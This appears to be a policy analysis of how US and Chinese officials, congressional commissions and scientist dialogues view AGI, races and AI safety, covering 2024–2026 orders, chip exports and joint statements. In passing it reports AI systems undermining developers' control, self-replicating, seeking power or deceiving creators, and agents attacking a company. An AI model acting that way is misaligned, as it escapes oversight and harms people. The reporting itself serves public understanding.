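The June 2026 order covers a much narrower danger than Biden's 2024 memorandum, when the government wanted to know about hacking, weapons, autonomous misbehaviour and AI that builds AI. Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's skill at hacking. As worded, it could leave out a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens or training its own successor.

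The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June. It is about getting existing models to soldiers and spies faster. It covers procurement, hiring, computing centres and training courses, and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In this context, Trump's promise to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" sounds less like a belief that whoever leads in AI can dictate to everyone else than it does alone. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change from Biden's memorandum as a move from governance first to adoption first. That description also fits China's AI Plus policy rather well.

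The memorandum does deal with control, requiring military AI to be "steerable". It defines this as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment, and it directs agencies to prioritise research on it. The same paragraph says that no company may be able to disable or alter a system that American forces depend on. Like the Chinese word for "controllable", the policy covers both systems that don't follow instructions and suppliers that might cut off their customers.

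### Trump's statements, September to November 2026

On 14 September Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". The Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (The Daily News, 2026) describes what provoked him. OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, several heads of AI companies wanted more government oversight, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development two days before the post. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

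The same day, Trump told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Basu notes that Trump had grouped the subject with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes, and had argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China.

Eight days later, at the UN, Trump announced that his government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He rejected any global scheme to control AI. He also said "we have to be careful" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*). On 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this to mean that he still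 opposed guardrails (*'Under human control'*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump gave a lunch for nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss AI's risks, and a few hours later he signed the order on the new name, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Company heads including Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed a nonbinding accord with the White House. Vance said on the occasion that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

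On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the *Washington Examiner* and many others reported. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds that Clayton would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

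In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

### What the new name means

The order of 29 September is almost certainly not an official announcement that superintelligence has arrived or soon will. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025, when he launched the Action Plan. He said that he disliked anything artificial, that the technology was "pure genius" and that somebody should change its name. At the UN he objected that "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the change as an attempt by Trump and company heads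 to improve the technology's image.

The government's websites support this. According to *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, on ai.gov, whoever has the largest "SI ecosystem" will set the global standards. The sentence is nearly identical to one in the 2025 Action Plan, with "AI" changed to "SI". A newer site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, applies the name to older policies too. It describes a July 2025 order on building data centres as one about the data centres "that power Super Intelligence". A foreign analyst who started with this site might conclude that Trump had been pursuing superintelligence for over a year before he adopted the word.

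Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A definition limited to systems that outperform people would make the term a claim about capability instead of a slogan. If the drafters keep the definition of AI already in federal law, which the June memorandum uses, the term will cover any system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals set by people, including spam filters. The 60 days ended on 28 November. That weekend Trump complained online that a *Fox News* presenter still said "artificial", and promised that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make his term compulsory.

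### Reading statements that change within weeks

Between 14 September and 19 November, Trump first said that AI needed no guardrail except him, then said that he didn't mind guardrails, and then opposed robust regulation. He may have changed his mind, adjusted his words to the audience, or never had a settled view.

A simple calculation shows how little such a sequence reveals. Suppose that a president who privately feared an AI takeover would dismiss the danger in 40 per cent of his public remarks and acknowledge it in the other 60. Suppose that for a president without the fear, the figures were the other way round. (All of these numbers are invented.) One dismissal then multiplies the odds that he lacks the fear by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One acknowledgement multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. After hearing both, the observer is back at the starting point:

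1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1

But Trump's statements contradict each other less than they seem to. On 14 September he denied that AI would take over and destroy humanity. The "bad elements" he mentioned in November could be hackers, fraud or deepfakes, and he could worry about those while still rejecting the idea of an AI takeover. He did not take back the word "hoax" in any later statement. He did shift on guardrails, at least in tone, and one possible reason is the congressional elections of 3 November. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already linked the public alarm about AI to election season.

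Trump's opposition to binding rules and his fear of losing the lead over China barely changed. He expressed both to very different audiences, in the June directives, the September posts and the November remarks, so they are the safest views to attribute to him. On other points, a reader can tell what he said on a given date but not what he believed a month later. A Chinese negotiator would therefore be unwise to treat "I don't mind guardrails" as an offer, or "hoax" as a final refusal.

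Trump's attention to AI is better documented than his beliefs about it. Within three weeks of the first "hoax" post, he had discussed AI at the UN, raised it with Xi, hosted people from the industry, signed an order and set up a task force. He spent some of his time on what to call AI, but he was giving the subject far more time than it appears to get in Beijing, judging by the Politburo's study sessions.

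### What the government has been willing to pay for

Washington's spending gives little sign that its leaders believe AGI is near. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and the White House says that by May 2026 eight companies had agreed to put their systems on its classified networks. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year. The same share today would be about $120 billion a year, and the four contracts together come to less than one per cent of that. The new computing facilities in the June memorandum depend on money that Congress has yet to approve. This is fairly weak evidence, because private companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and a president who expected AGI might let them pay for it.

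Trump's decisions on export controls are better evidence of what he believes, because he had a choice. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent share. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the H20. Trump did not allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

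This returns to the approach Sullivan abandoned in 2022, of staying a generation or two ahead and selling older chips. The approach makes sense for a government that sees AI as a market to dominate over decades. It would be much harder to justify if the government expected a race to a decisive advantage to end within two or three years, because the revenue is small and the chips could help the rival finish first. On balance, the chip sales are the best evidence that Trump's administration does not act on a belief that AGI is near and will be decisive, and Sacks's posts support the same conclusion.

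The administration's policy on pre-release testing is mixed evidence of what it believes. The scheme in the June order places very little burden on the government and delays companies by at most a month, and only if they volunteer. But the administration issued the order only sixteen months after its vice president had mocked hand-wringing about safety. The risk of hacking evidently changed its mind. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justifies the order on the grounds that models can find unknown weaknesses in software and exploit them with little human help. This danger could now be demonstrated, and the administration responded to it without adopting any view about AGI.

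The government has also gone beyond voluntary measures once. The Associated Press mentions that it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump claimed on 14 September to have stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Holding back a leading American model is a sacrifice for a president who wants to stay ahead of China, so the ban would be strong evidence of fear if the motive were clear. But the Pentagon was also trying to label Anthropic a security risk, so the ban may have come as much from a quarrel with the company as from alarm about what its model could do.

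### Congress

Members of Congress hold a wider range of views than the officials around either president. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, including for loss of control. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

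Neither bill has become law, and legislators can introduce a bill with little effort to take a position. Still, the two bills show that some elected Americans of both parties regard superintelligence as a real prospect and want the state to stop or supervise it. Trump has proposed nothing close to this. The number of senators who hold this view would matter if a bargain with China took the form of a treaty, because two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it.

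## What did US commissions tell Congress about China and AGI?

Congress also gets nonbinding advice on AI and China from its own commissions. Congressional leaders choose most of the members. Two of these commissions have considered AGI, and they gave very different advice about it.

The National Security Commission on AI worked from 2018 to 2021 under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce appointed the rest. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years. It thought more general AI abilities might bring sudden leaps and new risks, and advised the government to watch the research and invest in keeping AI systems in line with human goals. It wanted regular high-level talks with China about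 science and technology, and didn't ask for a race to AGI.

Schmidt later founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue this work. Its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) cites the 2021 report in support of regularly comparing American technology with rivals' technology. Such a comparison for AGI would have helped the second commission, which took up the subject in 2024.

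Congress created the permanent U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, around the time lawmakers were debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch. The party leaders in the House and Senate appoint three members each. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, with a Republican and a Democrat co-chairing each.

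The commission's reports have support from both parties, but its members' views of China vary less than that suggests. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg calls the commission's stance generally hardline in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. The commission's mandate is to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, which doesn't require any member to know much about AI.

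### The recommendation of November 2024

The commission's top recommendation in 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. As part of this, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress let the executive branch sign large multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that Congress have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

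The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second describes superintelligence. A laboratory might achieve AGI years before superintelligence, so Congress could not have told from this definition when the programme had succeeded. The recommendation also gave no budget or deadline.

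### The evidence about China

The commission never directly argues that China is trying to build AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) counted only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Any evidence of China's intentions would have to come from the chapter's general account of Chinese AI.

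Some of that account does show great ambition. The commission describes the 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and state-led investment in semiconductors that may have reached $197.5 billion since 2014. In October 2023 Chinese ministries set out to raise China's total computing power by about half in two years. The commission also recalls Project 596, the national effort that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. This is the chapter's closest parallel to a Chinese Manhattan Project, but the commission mentions it as an early case of technological nationalism and doesn't suggest that Beijing has an equivalent for AI.

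Other parts of the chapter make a Chinese race to AGI look less likely. The commission covers the launch of AI Plus, which promotes AI adoption. Baidu's Robin Li complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them, which would be surprising if the state were concentrating its resources on one goal. Companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show censors that a model's answers were "safe". Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 directly involved AI, and more than half of those were for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance. The commission described China's results across the main parts of the AI competition as "mixed success".

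The same chapter supports its recommendation on quantum technology better. It reports that experts expect quantum sensors to become useful between 2024 and 2029, and quantum computers that can break codes probably not before 2030. The commission gives no comparable forecast for AGI, although it calls for a wartime-style effort to build it.

The chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, which commissioner Jacob Helberg helped chair. According to its summary, CSET's testimony at the hearing covered investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and how China governs it. A witness could discuss all of these subjects without forming a view on whether the Politburo wants AGI.

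This evidence supports a general recommendation to stay ahead of China in AI, but not an emergency programme on the grounds that China is racing to AGI. The commission had another argument that doesn't depend on China's plans. It believed that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". Helberg similarly told Reuters, in remarks reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power. If that holds for AGI, the United States might want to get it first even if nobody in Beijing had thought about it. But the recommendation would then depend on the belief that AGI would provide a decisive advantage, and the commission offers no evidence for that.

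### The critics and the commissioners

Helberg did tell Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI." Lovely asked him for comment and got no reply. Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens.

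Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described the company OpenAI as "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, but they have little bearing on what China wants. In October 2026 the commission published a plain-English glossary of AI terms for Congress, according to its website.

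A reader called Seth objected that Lovely's evidence was weak because it relied partly on the 2017 plan, and almost everyone had changed their minds about AI since then. Seth argued that if China had adopted a secret policy of racing to AGI, it had probably done so recently. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of such a policy was itself fairly convincing evidence against it.

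That argument is strong only if the commission searched thoroughly. As a hawkish body, it had every reason to print whatever it found, but its account of Chinese AI doesn't discuss BIGAI or Liang Wenfeng's statement earlier in 2024 that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI. Neither would have shown that Beijing was racing, but both were public and obvious places to start. The lack of evidence in the report is therefore a better indication of how the commission worked than of what China was doing.

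In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Kuiken says that he proposed the recommendation to his fellow commissioners himself. He told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This argument for acting without evidence has some force, since governments do get surprised, and DeepSeek had surprised Washington a few weeks before the interview. But the same reasoning would justify an emergency programme for almost any technology, whatever the rival was doing. A Chinese official who reasoned as Kuiken did would also have had better grounds for alarm than he did, because an American commission had publicly called for a race.

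Axios also asked about loss of control. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that people would have to confront the risks along the way. He did not say whether either government could control it. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, thought the Trump administration might accept some regulation in time. He was more worried about American complacency while China "surged ahead".

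In 2024 the commission also described China's part in international discussions of AI safety as "surface-level engagement", mainly because China had avoided firm commitments on military AI. That is a reasonable complaint about weapons, but it does not show that talks about losing control of AI would fail. None of the chapter's recommendations concerns such talks.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

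A year later the commission had a different first priority. All 12 members approved the *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Its top recommendation, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, was a new body for "economic statecraft" that would bring together the offices that run export controls and sanctions. The commission also proposed a large programme for quantum technology. It argued that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commission was still making an argument about the first mover, but now mainly for quantum computing, with AI mentioned in brackets.

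By 2026 the commission's account of China's AI strategy was much closer to that of people who doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. Its research paper *Two Loops* (2026) still uses the 2024 definition of AGI and describes a contest over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. But it says China's advantage lies in open models and factories. Cheap models help Chinese companies use AI in manufacturing, logistics and robotics, which gives them real-world data. Other countries could find this hard to copy even if they still had the best models.

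In August 2026 the commission published a paper on how China collects and sells data. Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI programme less than two years before, said that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, takes the remark from a Reuters report. It also describes the commission's visit to China in late July, its first in seven years, during which Kuiken complained that the Chinese had refused many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, explained that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in American policy, not a neutral investigator. Chinese technology executives would take a risk by speaking to it frankly, and China would gain little. So the commission's hardline reports make it harder for its members to learn what Chinese companies and officials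 are trying to do.

The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on China's "bid to control the AI stack", from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's summary of its 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme. The commission wants independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. It is worried about data leaks and hacking, as Beijing is about foreign AI.

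The commission's recommendation on chips best shows its current priorities. It would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. That rule would protect American buyers from a shortage, but like Trump's own chip sales, it fits poorly with a belief in a race to a decisive advantage. The commission may support stricter limits elsewhere, but its priorities have clearly changed since 2024, and it seems to have let the AGI recommendation lapse without withdrawing it.

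### What became of the advice

Congress did not fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. In February 2025 the commissioners were still promoting their report in Washington, and Axios noted that Congress was busy with the budget. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists AI tools, government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The commission may have influenced the comparison, but people have used the Manhattan Project as a model for many kinds of programmes, and the order doesn't make AGI a goal.

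Congress has since heard the opposite view of China. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). In November, a joint investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) focused on the spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models through the American economy. The chairmen compared the problem to Huawei, whose network equipment American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. None of the report's main findings or recommendations is about AGI, though its classified annex may cover other subjects.

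The claim that China is racing to AGI may have spread more widely than the programme it was meant to justify. It reached the public through Helberg's remark to Reuters, in a story of about 300 words that Lovely expected far more people to read than the report. Helberg advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American government, so he had an interest in the matter. A few weeks after the story, Trump chose him as an under secretary of state, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. His views on Chinese intentions then mattered much more to American policy, though the evidence for them had not improved. The 2024 report is good evidence that a few influential appointees believed in an AGI race, but an official who cites it as a congressional finding that China had joined that race is relying on one commissioner's remark to a reporter.

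## What do meetings between Chinese and Western experts show?

When American congressional commissioners visited China in July 2026, the Chinese refused many of the meetings they wanted. Scientists and former officials have found it easier to meet, through Track 2 dialogues (between non-officials) and Track 1.5 dialogues (which officials join in a private capacity). The Chinese participants, some of whom also advise the state, have signed statements that express far more fear of advanced AI than any Chinese leader has expressed in public, so it matters whether anyone in power is listening to them.

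### The channels

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two were mainly about frontier AI safety, while China and the United States alone had at least 40 dialogues on all subjects. Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and people from companies. The number of Track 2 dialogues has since increased, according to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). The most prominent safety dialogue has also met three more times since Concordia's count.

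The best-known talks on military AI, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, began in 2019. In the early rounds, participants discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how much human supervision such weapons need. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* argues that the talks explored new issues before the two governments had fully developed their positions. The closest thing to an official result is the agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much credit the experts deserve, because both governments had their own good reasons to want human control.

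Other dialogues cover narrower subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy talks in Beijing in October 2025, with semiconductors on the agenda, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A trilateral dialogue run by INHR/CNAS produced recommendations on AI and biotechnology, which did not necessarily reflect every participant's view.

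In April 2026, three American specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, they say they made "the American case" and found a basis for more structured talks. Less than five months later, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. American experts' views on this subject can differ from their president's as much as Chinese experts' views differ from their own president's.

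### Five meetings, five statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, have produced the strongest joint statements. Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from AI companies.

The first meeting was at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Nineteen people signed the statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), four of them from Chinese institutions. They wrote that future AI systems might "escape human control altogether" and that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on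 safety. They also called for "red lines", but didn't say where the lines should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down along with every copy.

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they wanted to prohibit AI that can copy itself, improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators without human direction, and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. More than half of the roughly two dozen signatories worked at Chinese institutions. They included Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

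The next statement, from Venice in September 2024, was about enforcement. The signatories proposed international agreements for AI emergencies and more research on verifying what states and companies claim about their systems. The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines.

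The scientists' earlier statements had focused on future AI systems, but in Shanghai in July 2025 they said that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the standards.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on people misusing AI. Participants expected that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration's full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), proposes requiring developers to test a model and delay its release when it reaches certain levels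 of hacking ability, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Loss of control appears only in the last paragraph, among the "broader set of risks ahead".

Loss of control was still an unsolved problem when the scientists shifted their emphasis away from it. A month after the London meeting, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The more obvious reason for the shift, given in the statement, is that cyberattacks were the nearer danger. The new emphasis may also be good tactics, since Alvin Graylin expects the Chinese authorities to be more open to proposals of this kind. A leader can agree to keep cyberweapons away from terrorists without believing that AGI is near, or even possible.

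### Who signed, and whom do they advise?

Several Chinese signatories have close ties to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that she and Yao were at the launch of China's AI safety association in Paris. Xue Lan of Tsinghua signed the same three statements and chaired the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019.

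The less famous signatories are the most useful for judging official opinion. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, among those who signed in Shanghai. One of them, Wei Kai, is now a vice-chair of the AI safety group at China's national standards body. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also attended the Shanghai dialogue. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). CAICT also supplied the lecturer for the January 2026 Politburo session at which Xi warned of technology going out of control.

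So the message from these meetings can reach the people who write Chinese standards, and possibly the Politburo, but it can weaken along the way. In November 2025, four months after two of its employees signed the Shanghai statement, CAICT published a long report on AI safety that ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, which IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes as closely involved in the dialogues, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Premier Li Qiang visited the academy at about the same time, but Concordia AI found only a brief reference to safety in the public material from his visit, on one of the academy's slides.

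Scientists at the Beijing and Shanghai meetings have also spoken directly to senior officials. The organisers say that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but the organisers have an interest in saying so, and officials can express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything. On 24 July 2025, Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party Secretary and a Politburo member, met the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who was in the city for the Shanghai dialogue then under way. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and spoke of building a robust governance framework.

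A warning at that month's World AI Conference is a better sign of what Chinese leaders hear. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in April, said there that people could lose control of AI that keeps improving itself (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). His warning weakens Helen Toner's inference that the choice of an "old-school" lecturer showed little interest in the newest developments. Zheng may not have told the Politburo the same thing, but Xi is more likely to have heard about loss of control in April 2025 than the readout alone would suggest.

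The meetings' links to the American government are harder to find. Nobody who signed the first four statements listed a post in it, although an official from Singapore's technology agency signed the Venice statement. Bengio and Hinton, the best-known Western participants, both work in Canada. One signatory of the Venice and Shanghai statements worked at Anthropic, but nobody listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer. A Chinese official who took the statements as the American position would be badly misled.

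### Did the scientists' phrases reach Xi?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track 2 dialogues, thinks at least one such dialogue influenced Xi. In April 2025 Xi said that AI could be a public good for the world. Singer wrote in DigiChina that the phrase "global public good" was "directly borrowed" from texts such as the Venice statement. If he is right, this would be good evidence that scientists can put their ideas in front of China's top leader.

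The evidence doesn't support the claim well. The Venice signatories called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it and should help provide it. Xi used the phrase for AI itself, in a passage on helping the Global South. Another contributor to the same forum, Kevin Neville, thought Xi's phrase simply fitted China's broader diplomacy.

The Chinese wording also suggests that Xi did not take the phrase from the Venice statement. The signatories in Venice wrote 全球公共产品 (global public good), while Xi said 国际公共产品 (international public good). He had used the same phrase in his October 2022 report to the Party Congress to describe the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In May 2020 he had promised that a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine would be a 全球公共产品. The Ditchley statement had already called AI safety a "global public good" in English,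 but its Chinese version used 全球的共同利益 (a common interest of the whole world). If anyone borrowed, the translators in Venice may have adopted a term that the Party already liked.

Chinese officials have since used the phrase mostly about access to AI, which has little to do with what the scientists in Venice wanted. In July 2025, Li Qiang presented AI as an international public good while proposing a new world AI organisation to help the Global South, according to TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025).

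"Red lines" is a more plausible case. In January 2024, three months after the Ditchley statement, Li Qiang spoke at Davos of red lines that AI must not cross, according to Concordia AI. But the metaphor is common in Chinese policy, and officials have long used it for the minimum area of farmland.

Chinese officials voiced at least one of these ideas before the experts did. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said this at the Security Council in July 2023, three months before the scientists at Ditchley asked for a way to shut down dangerous systems. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control also follows earlier official statements. A Chinese vice-minister stressed human control at Britain's AI safety summit in November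 2023, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi did the same the following March.

The escape scenario in China's AI Safety Governance Framework did not necessarily come from the Beijing red lines, even though the framework came out six months later and both mention AI that copies itself and seeks power. The committee behind the framework had finished a security standard for generative AI in February 2024, a month before the scientists met in Beijing. That standard already mentioned deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks. These cover most of the Beijing list, though the standard contained no concrete measures against them. The committee's experts and the scientists were probably reading the same research, and some of them knew each other.

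### How much do the signatures prove?

The organisers invite people who are already concerned, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence of how common the concern is. If China had 1,000 senior AI scientists and only 2 per cent of them feared a catastrophe (both numbers are invented), those 20 scientists would still outnumber the 15 people from Chinese institutions who signed in Shanghai, the largest Chinese group at any of the first four meetings.

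Chinese participants who work for the state or its universities may also need permission to attend. If an official had to approve the trip, Beijing at least tolerated a public statement that AI might destroy humanity. But the signatories would also have had reason to leave out anything their superiors would dislike, which makes their signatures slightly weaker evidence of what they personally believe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that the Party's political goals seriously constrain individual scientists and companies, whatever they agree to with foreigners.

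A company can also sign a statement without changing what it does. Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement against AI that improves itself without human direction, yet he has described his route to AGI as feeding the results of an AI's actions back into the model. The two are compatible if people supervise each step, but the statement doesn't require Zhipu to show that they do, and nobody is responsible for checking. Hosting a dialogue takes more effort than signing its statement, so the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory's role as a partner in the 2025 meeting is slightly stronger evidence than a signature.

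Much of what outsiders know about these dialogues comes from people involved in them. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an early case for such meetings. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. Their involvement doesn't make their facts wrong, but they are likely to notice signs that the meetings have influence sooner than signs that the meetings are being ignored.

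A survey that asked a broad sample of experts in both countries the same questions would avoid most of these problems. The closest is from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave this an even chance of happening within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. The gap between China and the United States alone was similar.

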